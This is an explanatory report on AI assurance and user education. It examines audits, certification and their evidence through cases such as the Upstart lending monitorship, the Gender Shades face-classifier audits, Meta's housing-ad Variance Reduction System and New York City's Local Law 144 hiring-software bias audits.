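# AI Assurance and User Education: What They Involve and Whether They Reduce Harm

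## What assurance and user education are, and how they could prevent harm

AI assurance means measuring and evaluating an AI system, or the organisation that makes it, against stated criteria and communicating the result to others. User education teaches people who use AI systems, or who encounter them without choosing to, how to recognise errors, limits and deception.

Assurance has a more settled vocabulary than user education, most of it from accounting and product safety. The central term is the audit, a structured examination of a system or organisation against criteria, ending in a written finding. Usage varies a little. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) keep "audit" for checks on what a finished system does and use "assurance" for work that also covers how people designed and built it. They still treat an audit as one part of assurance.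 In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government put the British assurance market at 524 companies and roughly 12,500 employees, but acknowledged that the quality of what they sell is unclear.

### Who checks a loan-scoring model

A loan-scoring model uses facts about an applicant to estimate how likely that person is to repay. A skewed estimate can lead a lender to deny someone a loan, so several parties have reason to check the model's estimates.

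The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, describes how banks commonly divide the work of checking models they build themselves. The developers test the model. Validators then check whether the design is sound and whether the predictions match what borrowers later did. Internal audit judges whether the validation was rigorous, without repeating the earlier work. These reviewers can see everything, work largely to the bank's own policies, and report to the bank's managers. Their shared employer is a weakness, so the guidance calls for reviewers with enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to force a change. The guidance is not binding and does not cover generative AI. If the bank buys its model from a vendor, reviewers have less access, because the vendor may withhold the code, the data and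 the method.

Most AI audits are internal, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that the public does not always hear of them. Outside audits often begin with a complaint. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a US advocacy group, published a report on lenders that use data about applicants' education, including Upstart, an online platform with a machine-learning model. The group concluded that otherwise similar applicants paid more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this. In December, Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed on an outside examination. The agreement required Upstart itself to sign the contract with the examiner, the law firm Relman Colfax (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020).

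Relman Colfax had access to the model and the data behind it, which the critics had lacked. It tested for proxies, meaning variables that help to predict repayment largely because they track race, sex or another protected trait, and found no good evidence of any. It also followed the American legal test for disparate impact, which does not require intent to discriminate. This involved examining whether the model disadvantages one group disproportionately, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would still serve that need. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of four public reports, describes a significant gap in approvals for Black applicants and an alternative model that would probably have narrowed it.

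Upstart adopted nearly all of Relman Colfax's recommendations but declined a key one. Because any measurement of a model's accuracy is uncertain, the firm wanted Upstart to accept a fairer model if its accuracy was likely to fall within the existing model's range of uncertainty. Upstart answered that this would reduce accuracy too much. But a lender that insists on exactly equal accuracy will hardly ever find an alternative it has to adopt, so even elaborate testing will change very little.

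Whether this audit was independent depends on the definition. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary of the two main international standards bodies, classifies assessments by the assessor's interest. A first-party assessment is done by the provider or a consultant it controls, a second-party assessment by a buyer or someone who represents users, and a third-party assessment by a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) classifies auditors by contract instead. An auditor under contract to the audited company is second-party, and only an auditor without such a contract is third-party. Relman Colfax is third-party under the first scheme and second-party under the second. This report uses the first scheme because it is more useful for comparing cases, so a third-party audit here means an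 audit by a body that neither built nor uses the system, whoever pays for it. Who pays still matters, as an experiment with pollution auditors (described further on) shows.

The criteria can also change even if the model does not. Relman Colfax tested partly against the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the US consumer finance regulator removed the disparate-impact test from that act's main rule, effective July 2026. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* says the test survives under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. An auditor who found the same gap in the same model today would have fewer legal grounds for objecting to it.

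Other forms of assurance produce a statement that somebody can show to a customer or regulator. Certification is a written statement by an outside body that a product, person or organisation meets a standard; when the maker issues the statement itself, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. A certificate covers only what is in its scope, so one for a lender's management procedures does not certify that its model treats applicants fairly. Accreditation is official recognition that a certifier, laboratory or auditor is competent and impartial. In Britain, UKAS grants accreditation, and in September 2025 the UK government found that none of the existing certificates of skill in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation.

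Finally, conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. Depending on the law, either the maker or an outside body carries it out. The EU's AI Act requires this assessment for high-risk systems, including those that govern access to essential services such as credit. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2027 as the start date for those duties.

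### Teaching the person

User education takes more varied forms, which differ mainly in when they reach people. School lessons come years before students need them. Workplace training comes closer to when people use AI, and employers can fit it to a particular tool. Public campaigns try to reach everyone with one simple message, such as a warning about cloned voices on the phone. Instructions and warnings inside a product appear while people are using it, when they may be in a hurry to click past them. All of these are meant to build AI literacy, the knowledge and skill needed to use AI systems sensibly and judge what they produce.

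At the bank, the first candidate for training is the loan officer who sees the score. She can over-rely on the model by accepting a wrong score, or under-rely on it by rejecting a right one. Training that teaches only suspicion will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. The applicant is harder to help. He may learn to ask why he was refused and to correct an error in his file, but he never sees the model, and he can't find out that it scores people like him too low without data on thousands of applicants.

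Education can help where assurance doesn't reach, because people carry their skills from one system to the next, including systems that nobody has audited, such as a voice-cloning tool that a fraudster would not submit for certification. The two also support each other. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators accept that serious risk can remain after rigorous validation, and they advise people who use a model's output to understand its limits. Assurance can help find those limits, which must be known before they can be taught.

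### From a check to less harm

Four questions apply to any assurance or user education measure: whom or what did it reach (coverage), what did it catch or, for education, what did people learn (detection), what changed as a result (response), and did harm fall (outcome)?

An invented example shows why each of them matters. Suppose a city has many harmful scoring systems, and audits cover half of them. The auditors find 60% of the faults in the systems they examine, and the makers fix half of the faults found. The share of harm removed is then

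0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15,

or about 15%. None of the three figures looks like a failure on its own, yet 85% of the harm remains. Better auditing alone would not rescue the scheme: perfect detection would raise the result only to 25%. If makers fix nothing, the result is zero however good the auditors are.

The calculation assumes that harm is spread evenly over systems and faults, and that a fix removes all the harm its fault caused. If the audited half are the more careful firms and account for only a fifth of the harm, the result falls to 6%. New York City's law on audits of hiring software may have a similar coverage problem, since the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* judges the law's scope too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Audits could even increase harm. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) warns of audit washing, where an inadequate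 audit lends credibility to a poor system, and people who trust a bad system more will presumably use it more. The calculation also leaves out a possible benefit, which is that a maker who expects a serious audit may fix faults before the auditor arrives.

Outsiders have the least control over how an organisation responds to an audit. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* treats an audit as unfinished until the audited organisation has to act on the result or face consequences. Upstart faced a public report and the displeasure of two advocacy groups, which was enough to make it follow most of the recommendations. The response went further in the Netherlands, where the agency that pays student grants used a simple rule-based risk profile from 2012 to 2023 to choose whom to check for misuse. After concerns about fairness, the agency opened its data to outside auditors, who found that the profile discriminated.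 *Can AI be Auditable?* credits the audits with leading to recourse for the affected students.

Education also prevents harm through a chain of steps. A hypothetical course on AI-made scams might reach 40% of the people whom scammers would otherwise cheat. If half of those people learn to spot the trick, and half of the learners remember to apply the skill when the call comes, the course prevents 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%, of the harm. If only 60% of the learners still have the skill a year later, the figure drops to 6% unless someone repeats the course. Attendance records measure only the first step. A legal duty can also stop short of requiring results. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that an EU compromise text on AI literacy requires supporting measures but doesn't guarantee a specific level of literacy for each individual.

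### What could show that harm fell

Evidence on the last question is scarce. Kim and colleagues found that most approaches to evaluating AI systems lack empirical tests of whether they work. They support their own proposal with two pilot applications and six expert interviews, which they describe as early evidence.

The weakest kind of evidence is a descriptive count, such as the number of audits done, faults found or people trained. Researchers can use counts to measure coverage and sometimes detection, but not to estimate what would have happened without the safeguard. A before-and-after comparison with a control group gives a better estimate. Researchers follow organisations that adopted the safeguard and similar ones that did not, and check whether harm fell more in the first group. This removes the effect of any trend that both groups share, such as a recession that cuts lending everywhere,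 but the adopters may still have differed in some way nobody measured. A randomised trial addresses this problem by assigning the safeguard at random.

The best trial of auditing studied pollution audits rather than AI. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an Indian state where industrial plants had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. Under that system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Duflo and colleagues add in a shorter summary that auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for airborne particles, when the true share was 59%. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, but auditors charged only about 24,000, so many had probably skipped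 some of the tests.

For roughly half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, sent a second team to recheck a fifth of the readings, and in the second year tied pay to accuracy. False passes fell by 80%. Pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. Because the changes were introduced together, their separate effects are unknown. The results also need care when applied to AI, because the Gujarat regulator could cut off a plant's water and electricity, and no instrument can measure unfairness the way one can measure smoke. Still, researchers have rarely followed an audit reform all the way from the auditor's pay to the harm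 itself, as they did here.

The evidence for certification is less clear, because the organisations that seek a certificate may have been safer from the start. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 Danish workplaces that obtained a well-known safety certificate with 12,297 that did not. Three years after certification, the certified workplaces had a 15% lower risk of severe accidents, but their risk had already been 14% lower two years before they got the certificate. Either safer workplaces had sought it out, or workplaces had improved while preparing for it, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

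Selection may not fully explain why certified workplaces are safer. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied the same certificate in the United States. They also found that safer workplaces were the ones that applied. But when they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared changes over time, they estimated that certification cut injuries and illnesses by 20%. In *The consequences of ISO 45001*, Joo and Baek (2023) compared Korean workplaces that held the successor certificate with matched workplaces that did not, and found no significant difference in injuries. They suggest this is partly because the standard does not require good safety results.

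A bank that wants a careful supplier can use a certificate as a signal even if certification never made any supplier more careful. If a legislature requires every supplier to obtain one, the certificate will no longer distinguish careful firms from careless ones, so the legislature needs to know whether certification itself makes firms more careful. Similarly, people who complete voluntary courses may fall for fewer scams because they were already wary when they enrolled.

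## Two audits that changed a product: face analysis and Meta's housing ads

An audited company is usually free to ignore the auditor's findings. In two cases, companies changed their products and academics then tested the new versions. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii revised their software that predicts a person's gender from a photograph after an academic audit exposed its errors. Meta changed the system that determines which users see a housing ad after the US government sued it.

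### Face analysis

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the three companies' gender classifiers in April and May 2017. Developers sent a photograph to these classifiers over the internet and got back the label "male" or "female". The companies' documentation gave no accuracy figures on any existing gender test, and the existing collections of test photographs would probably have overstated the classifiers' accuracy anyway. About 80% and 86% of the people in the two collections that Buolamwini and Gebru checked had lighter skin, so a classifier could fail on darker skin and still have a high average accuracy.

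The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. All six parliaments have a high share of women, and most people in these countries have skin near the light or dark end of the colour range. A dermatologist graded the skin type of each face on a six-point scale, and the researchers then grouped the faces as lighter or darker.

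Over all the portraits, Microsoft's classifier was wrong 6.3% of the time, Megvii's (sold as Face++) 10.0% and IBM's 12.1%. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the portraits but between 61% and 72% of the errors. Poor photographs are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Rwandan and Senegalese portraits varied more in pose and lighting than the others, but the South African portraits were consistent in quality and covered both skin groups, and on those alone Microsoft's classifier mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else.

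In December 2017 the researchers sent the paper to the three companies, with the company names removed, to give them time to respond. They published it with the names included in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software in 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii took about 190. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the new versions in August 2018. They also tested two companies the first audit had not covered, Amazon and the much smaller Kairos. The table shows the share of each group that the software mislabelled.

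| Classifier | Darker women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Lighter men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
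| Kairos | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

The portraits include about 270 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's errors on them fell from roughly 56 to 4, while IBM's fell by only half. Accuracy did not fall for lighter-skinned men, and the three classifiers' overall error rates dropped by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points.

This evidence is better than most AI audits have produced, because outsiders ran the same test before and after and did not share the portraits with any company in between. Amazon and Kairos give some idea of how vendors performed in August 2018 if their error rates had not been published. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was close to the rates at IBM and Megvii before the audit, which suggests that face analysis had not simply improved everywhere in those fifteen months. A lack of money cannot explain Amazon's result, since the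 company is about the same size as IBM and Microsoft.

Amazon and Kairos still aren't a proper control group, because nobody tested them in 2017. They may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The researchers also chose only two companies, and not at random. They picked Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem, yet it still mislabelled more than a fifth of darker-skinned women six months after publication. Being named in an audit may push a company to act more than just knowing about the problem does, or a small company may simply need longer to retrain a model.

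A vendor can also tune its software to a test. The researchers kept their copy of the portraits private, but the paper describes the collection well enough for anyone to rebuild it from parliamentary websites. A company that trained on those faces would score better on them than on faces in general, and repeating the test could not reveal this. Testing on new faces with the same balance of sex and skin type would have shown whether a company had done so.

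The error rate also depends on which answers are counted. IBM ran its own version of the test on its new software and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with the outside researchers' 17%. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, while the researchers counted every answer. IBM's figure is therefore more useful to a developer who discards doubtful answers, and the researchers' figure is closer to what a developer who uses every answer would see.

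In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested a different task, face recognition, on 189 algorithms that made up most of the industry's products at the time. In one-to-one matching, where software decides whether two photographs show the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rate. A false match can let a stranger into someone's account or point the police to the wrong person, so it matters much more than a wrong gender label. These results are consistent with the improvement of 2018, but they show how little of the field it covered, since it concerned only gender labels from three vendors.

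The response also had effects that error rates don't measure. To get more varied training data, IBM compiled photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr, and the people in them had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset. In June 2020, during the protests over racial justice in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon suspended sales to the police. Campaigners and politicians had been citing the audit for two years by then, though its influence is impossible to separate from that of the protests. The suspension of sales may have done more than the better classifiers to protect people from misidentification by the police.

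### Meta's settlement and its metric

The face audits could press companies to change only through the embarrassment of published results, but Meta faced court action. In June 2022, the US Justice Department accused the company of letting advertisers aim housing ads by race, religion and sex, which federal housing law prohibits (Reuters, 2022). Meta denied wrongdoing but settled and paid the maximum legal penalty of $115,054. That was a trivial sum for a company of its size, and its promise to change how it delivers housing ads was the greater burden.

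Ad delivery is separate from targeting. A landlord may ask Meta to show an ad to every adult in a city, and Meta's software then picks the adults it predicts will respond. If women have clicked on such ads more often, the software will show the ad to more women, even though the landlord never asked for that. Earlier academic tests had found skews of this kind by race and gender.

The settlement required Meta to bring the audience that sees an ad closer to the audience that could have seen it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out the definitions. An impression is one showing of an ad to one user. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the ad impressions that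 this audience received in those 30 days. Its delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of the particular ad. The variance of the ad is then

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|,

where the sum runs over the groups. (This is not what statisticians call variance. They would call it the total variation distance.) Meta calculates it once for gender, with two groups, and once for race, with four: African American, Hispanic, white and other.

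Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, and Meta delivers 40% of an ad's impressions to men and 60% to women. The variance is

½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1.

So a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the baseline. The baseline weights people by how many ads they receive, so someone who spends hours a day on Facebook counts for more than someone who visits once a week.

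Meta cannot simply reassign impressions, because it sells each one in an automatic auction. Every ad that could appear in front of a user gets a score:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this user is to click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. The ad with the highest total value wins. Most advertisers set only a budget and let Meta bid for them. The Variance Reduction System, Meta's response to the settlement, multiplies the bid. In an invented example, an apartment ad has a bid of $1.00, a 5% estimated action rate and a quality score of 0.01. Its total value is 1.00 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06, so it loses to an ad with a total value of 0.07. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.5, the apartment ad's total value rises to 0.085 and it wins.

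Once an ad is running, the system periodically measures the variance, and a machine-learning module then decides for each user whether to raise or lower the bid. Meta trained the module to predict which adjustment would reduce the variance, using a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance measurement. Meta doesn't give it any user's race or gender. Advertisers don't see the bid adjustment or its effect on what they pay.

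Meta and the department also agreed on targets for coverage, the share of housing ads in a four-month reporting period whose variance stays within a given limit.

| Limit on variance | Ads with 300 or more impressions | Ads with 1,000 or more impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, within 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Gender, within 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

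The targets for race are looser. Users tell Meta their gender, but Meta has to estimate their race from surnames and postal codes. It assigns a person to a group if the estimated probability is at least 50%.

### What the outside reviewer could check

Guidehouse, an outside consultancy, checks whether Meta meets the targets. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, an arrangement also found among the auditors of leading AI developers, but the department had to consent to the choice. Every four months, Meta sends Guidehouse a line of data for each housing ad with at least 300 impressions. Each line gives the impressions by group for the ad and for its eligible audience, along with Meta's own variance figure. Guidehouse recalculates the variance, works out the coverage and compares it with the targets.

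This would expose an error in Meta's arithmetic or a missed target, but not wrong data. Guidehouse has no access to Meta's internal systems and runs no ads of its own, so it has little way to check whether the impressions Meta reports match the ones users saw. Meta also adds an undisclosed amount of random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy, and a discrepancy could always be attributed to that noise. Because Guidehouse receives no price data, it could not tell if the system made housing ads more expensive.

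No one checks Meta's figures a second time at the source, unlike the readings in the reformed Gujarat pollution audits. Imana and colleagues suggest that a reviewer could do this by buying test ads, as they did. Meta has since accepted closer inspection in another matter. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) describes settlements under which an independent auditor gets access to relevant company data, systems, records and staff, and reports to a committee of state attorneys general.

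### An independent test with paired ads

Imana and colleagues had even less access than Guidehouse, only what any advertiser has, but they could run an experiment. Meta applies the Variance Reduction System to any ad that the advertiser declares to be about housing. The researchers ran each ad twice, once with this declaration and once without, changing nothing else. Advertisers must declare real housing ads, so the researchers instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They knew of no rule against declaring a golf ad to be a housing ad, and doing so only makes its delivery stricter.

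The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina's public voter records, which list race and gender. Each audience had 30,000 people, split evenly between Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta tells advertisers the region of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. For the race tests, the researchers included only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from the others, so they could infer race from location. Each copy ran for a day on a budget of $20 and received around 1,500 impressions. Six ads, two traits and three repetitions made 36 pairs.

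The system did reduce variance. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of those pairs, the system brought it below 5%. Variance by gender was smaller to begin with, and 15 of the 18 ads (83%) were already within 5% with the system off. That is nearly the 84.5% that the settlement requires for larger ads. These were not housing ads, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that Meta may have needed to change little to meet the gender targets.

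One step in this measurement looks circular. Outsiders cannot see the eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of all the ads that ran with the system on. Those ads were bound to look fairly close to a baseline calculated from their own average. An independent check makes it more believable that the ads moved towards the make-up of the audience. Meta can match only some of the names on an uploaded list to user accounts, and it estimated that about 43% of the matched people were Black and 57% white, close to the researchers' baseline of 42% and 58%.

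With the system on, the same $20 also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.0%. The researchers broke the change down by group for the hair-product ad, which Meta's software would otherwise have shown mostly to Black women. In four of six pairs, both groups they compared (Black and white users, or women and men) saw less of the ad than before. Philosophers call this levelling down, where the gap closes because the better-off group loses while the other group gains nothing or loses as well.

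The experiment was small, confined to one state, and limited to two racial groups. The two copies of an ad also went to different people, to keep them from bidding against each other, and one may have faced tougher competition than the other. Three repetitions reduce that risk but do not remove it. The direction of the result is fairly convincing, but the exact percentages might well differ for a landlord with a larger budget.

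Meta had also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which the settlement sets no targets. The researchers declared the hair-product ad as a housing ad, a job ad and a credit ad in turn. Its audience was 43% to 44% Black under housing and 55% to 60% Black under jobs or credit. The job and credit figures were close to the 60% to 65% with the system off, and their variance stayed above 10%. The test covered only one ad and three audiences, but Meta says it used the same system for all three categories, so the most likely reason for the difference is that only housing had a target a court could enforce.

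### Meeting the target without the benefit

The goal is to keep people from missing out on housing because of their race or sex. The settlement measures only how impressions are split, and an even split does not ensure that goal is met. In an extreme example from Imana and colleagues, Meta shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman. Each sex receives half of the impressions, so with an even baseline the variance is zero, although 100 men and only one woman have seen the ad.

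A milder version could happen unintentionally. If the ad is shown once each to 500 men and twice each to 250 women, the impressions split evenly and the ad passes, but two thirds of the people who saw it are men. A system that raises its bids for women may well show the ad to the same few women repeatedly, especially if they use the platform most. Neither Guidehouse nor the department would notice, because Meta's data count impressions, not individuals.

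The system can also satisfy the formula by levelling down. In the same example, where men start with 400 impressions and women with 600, it could lower its bids for women until they also receive 400. The variance would fall from 0.1 to zero, but only because women lost 200 impressions, with no gain for men.

Another gap is that coverage counts an ad with a thousand impressions the same as one with a million. To estimate how much this could matter, the researchers used about 33,000 political ads from Meta's public archive, assuming that housing ads vary in size in a similar way. The target for race allows 19% of ads to exceed the 10% limit. A random 19% of the ads would account for about 19% of all impressions, but the largest 19% would account for 79%. Meta could therefore exempt its biggest advertisers and still report full compliance, though there is no evidence that it does.

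In Meta's favour, the measured disparity fell as the settlement required, and by a wide margin for race. The loss of reach may also matter less for housing than for other goods. A landlord with one apartment will let it once, whether 900 or 1,000 people see the ad, and a Black renter's chance of getting it depends partly on who else saw it. When a good is scarce, a fairer split among fewer viewers can be a gain. This argument is weaker for a development with hundreds of units, or for an ad about a mortgage programme open to all, where every person who misses the ad may lose something. It also depends on the split among the people who see the ad, which the settlement does not measure.

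A fairer split also doesn't have to cost this much. Imana and colleagues tried a simpler design that divides the budget equally among the groups and runs a separate campaign for each. They spent $5 on each of four campaigns, aimed at Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. In 36 such comparisons, the divided budget nearly always reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. This design is also easier to explain to an advertiser than a machine-learned bid multiplier.

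The design has its own problems. The researchers acknowledge that equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, since some groups cost more to reach. Few advertisers know the race of their audience, and a landlord who ran separate campaigns by race would be doing something close to what the government sued over. Meta would have to divide the budget itself, using the estimates of race it already makes. The researchers present the design mainly as proof that the extra cost comes from Meta's choice of method. Their other proposals are easier to adopt. A future settlement could use counts of individuals instead of impressions, set separate coverage targets for small and large ads, and forbid any fall in total impressions.

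It may be too late to revise the Meta settlement. When the two sides agreed on the targets, the Justice Department announced that court oversight would last through June 27, 2026. That date has passed, and it is unclear whether the court extended the agreement or whether Meta still runs the system. If oversight ended on schedule, Meta may keep the system for housing ads, but no court will enforce a target, as has been the case for job and credit ads all along.

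## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. It covers software that employers use to screen job applicants. Unlike the settlement, which gave Meta's ad system numerical targets, the law sets no level of fairness that the software has to reach. The city relied on publicity instead, expecting that applicants would read the results and avoid employers with biased software, which would make employers want fairer products.

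### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to "automated employment decision tools". These are programs that use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement about whom to hire or promote. A program that ranks CVs for a recruiter may count as one.

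The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains employers' duties in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either, but the city does not approve auditors. The employer must publish a summary of the audit results. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

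The law doesn't require an employer to act on a bad audit result. An employer could publish an audit showing that its software rejects nearly every Black applicant and keep using the software without violating Local Law 144, although it might well lose a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law. An applicant can ask for another form of assessment, but the employer has to provide one only if some other law, such as disability law, requires it.

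Under the department's rules, a tool is covered because it "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one of them needs an audit. For example, an employer that gives the software's score the same weight as a recruiter's opinion may fall outside the law.

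Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a research institute's comment on the draft rules, warned the city that the definition was too narrow. In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) read 46 comments from the last round of consultation and found that civil society groups asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, while industry wanted to keep it. The city kept the test, and each employer decides for itself whether its software meets it. Applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

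### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women for the next stage, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.45, and the impact ratio for women is

0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9.

The *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York requires a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group used in federal reporting, and each combination of sex and race or ethnicity.

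Readers usually judge the result by the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies have long applied to hiring. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage, though it does not prove illegal discrimination. Illegal discrimination can also occur when the ratio is above 0.8. Local Law 144 uses the federal ratio but does not adopt the 0.8 threshold.

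The women's impact ratio of 0.9 is above four fifths, but it leaves out applicants whose sex the employer did not record. Suppose another 40 women applied without their sex being recorded, and the tool selected 5 of them. The true selection rate for women would then be 50 of 140, or about 0.36, and the true impact ratio would be 0.36 / 0.50, or about 0.71, which is below four fifths. The auditor would still publish 0.9. The department forbids auditors to infer anyone's sex or race, so for these applicants the summary gives only their number.

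A reader can use that number to work out how far the ratio might be off. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), do this by supposing that all the unrecorded applicants belong to one group. If the tool selected *s* of the *n* recorded applicants in that group, and *x* applicants are unrecorded, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

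In the example, the women's rate could be anywhere from 45/140 (0.32) to 85/140 (0.61). Dividing by the men's rate of 0.50 gives a ratio between 0.64 and 1.21. The published ratio of 0.9 is therefore compatible with either a serious disadvantage or an advantage for women.

When a tool scores applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a disparity among the top candidates, who are often the only ones an employer interviews. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are interviewed at a third of the men's rate.

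### Few employers published an audit

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits in October and November 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, searching as a determined job seeker might. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

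Wright and colleagues point out that a missing audit doesn't prove an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may have posted the audit where the students failed to find it. Outsiders cannot tell these cases from violations, a situation the researchers call "null compliance", so they cannot count the employers that break the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had chosen not to use its screening software for jobs in New York.

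Employers also had a financial reason not to publish their audits. A published audit with a low ratio would help the plaintiff in a discrimination case, which can cost an employer far more than the maximum fine of $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed an audit with two low ratios from its website before the students began their search, though nobody outside the company knows why.

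The published audits mostly showed favorable results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors told the same group of researchers that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fall below that level. Employers with good results may have been more willing to publish them, though the study's data are not enough to confirm this. The sample also consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

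A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues, from July 2023 to November 2024, found more audits but led to much the same conclusion. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, where an audit means the results for one tool and one type of job. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had posted one. According to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies use software to manage applications. Not all of that software scores applicants, so the true gap is smaller than these figures imply, but 2% would still be poor coverage unless very few of these companies use software that does.

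The law requires a new audit every year. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using their tools. Others had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so anyone who had not saved a copy lost access to the earlier results.

### What the audits contained

An applicant who found one of these reports would have learned little about the employer. The most common problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. When Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits like those in the example above, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that this calculation is pessimistic, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead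 that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

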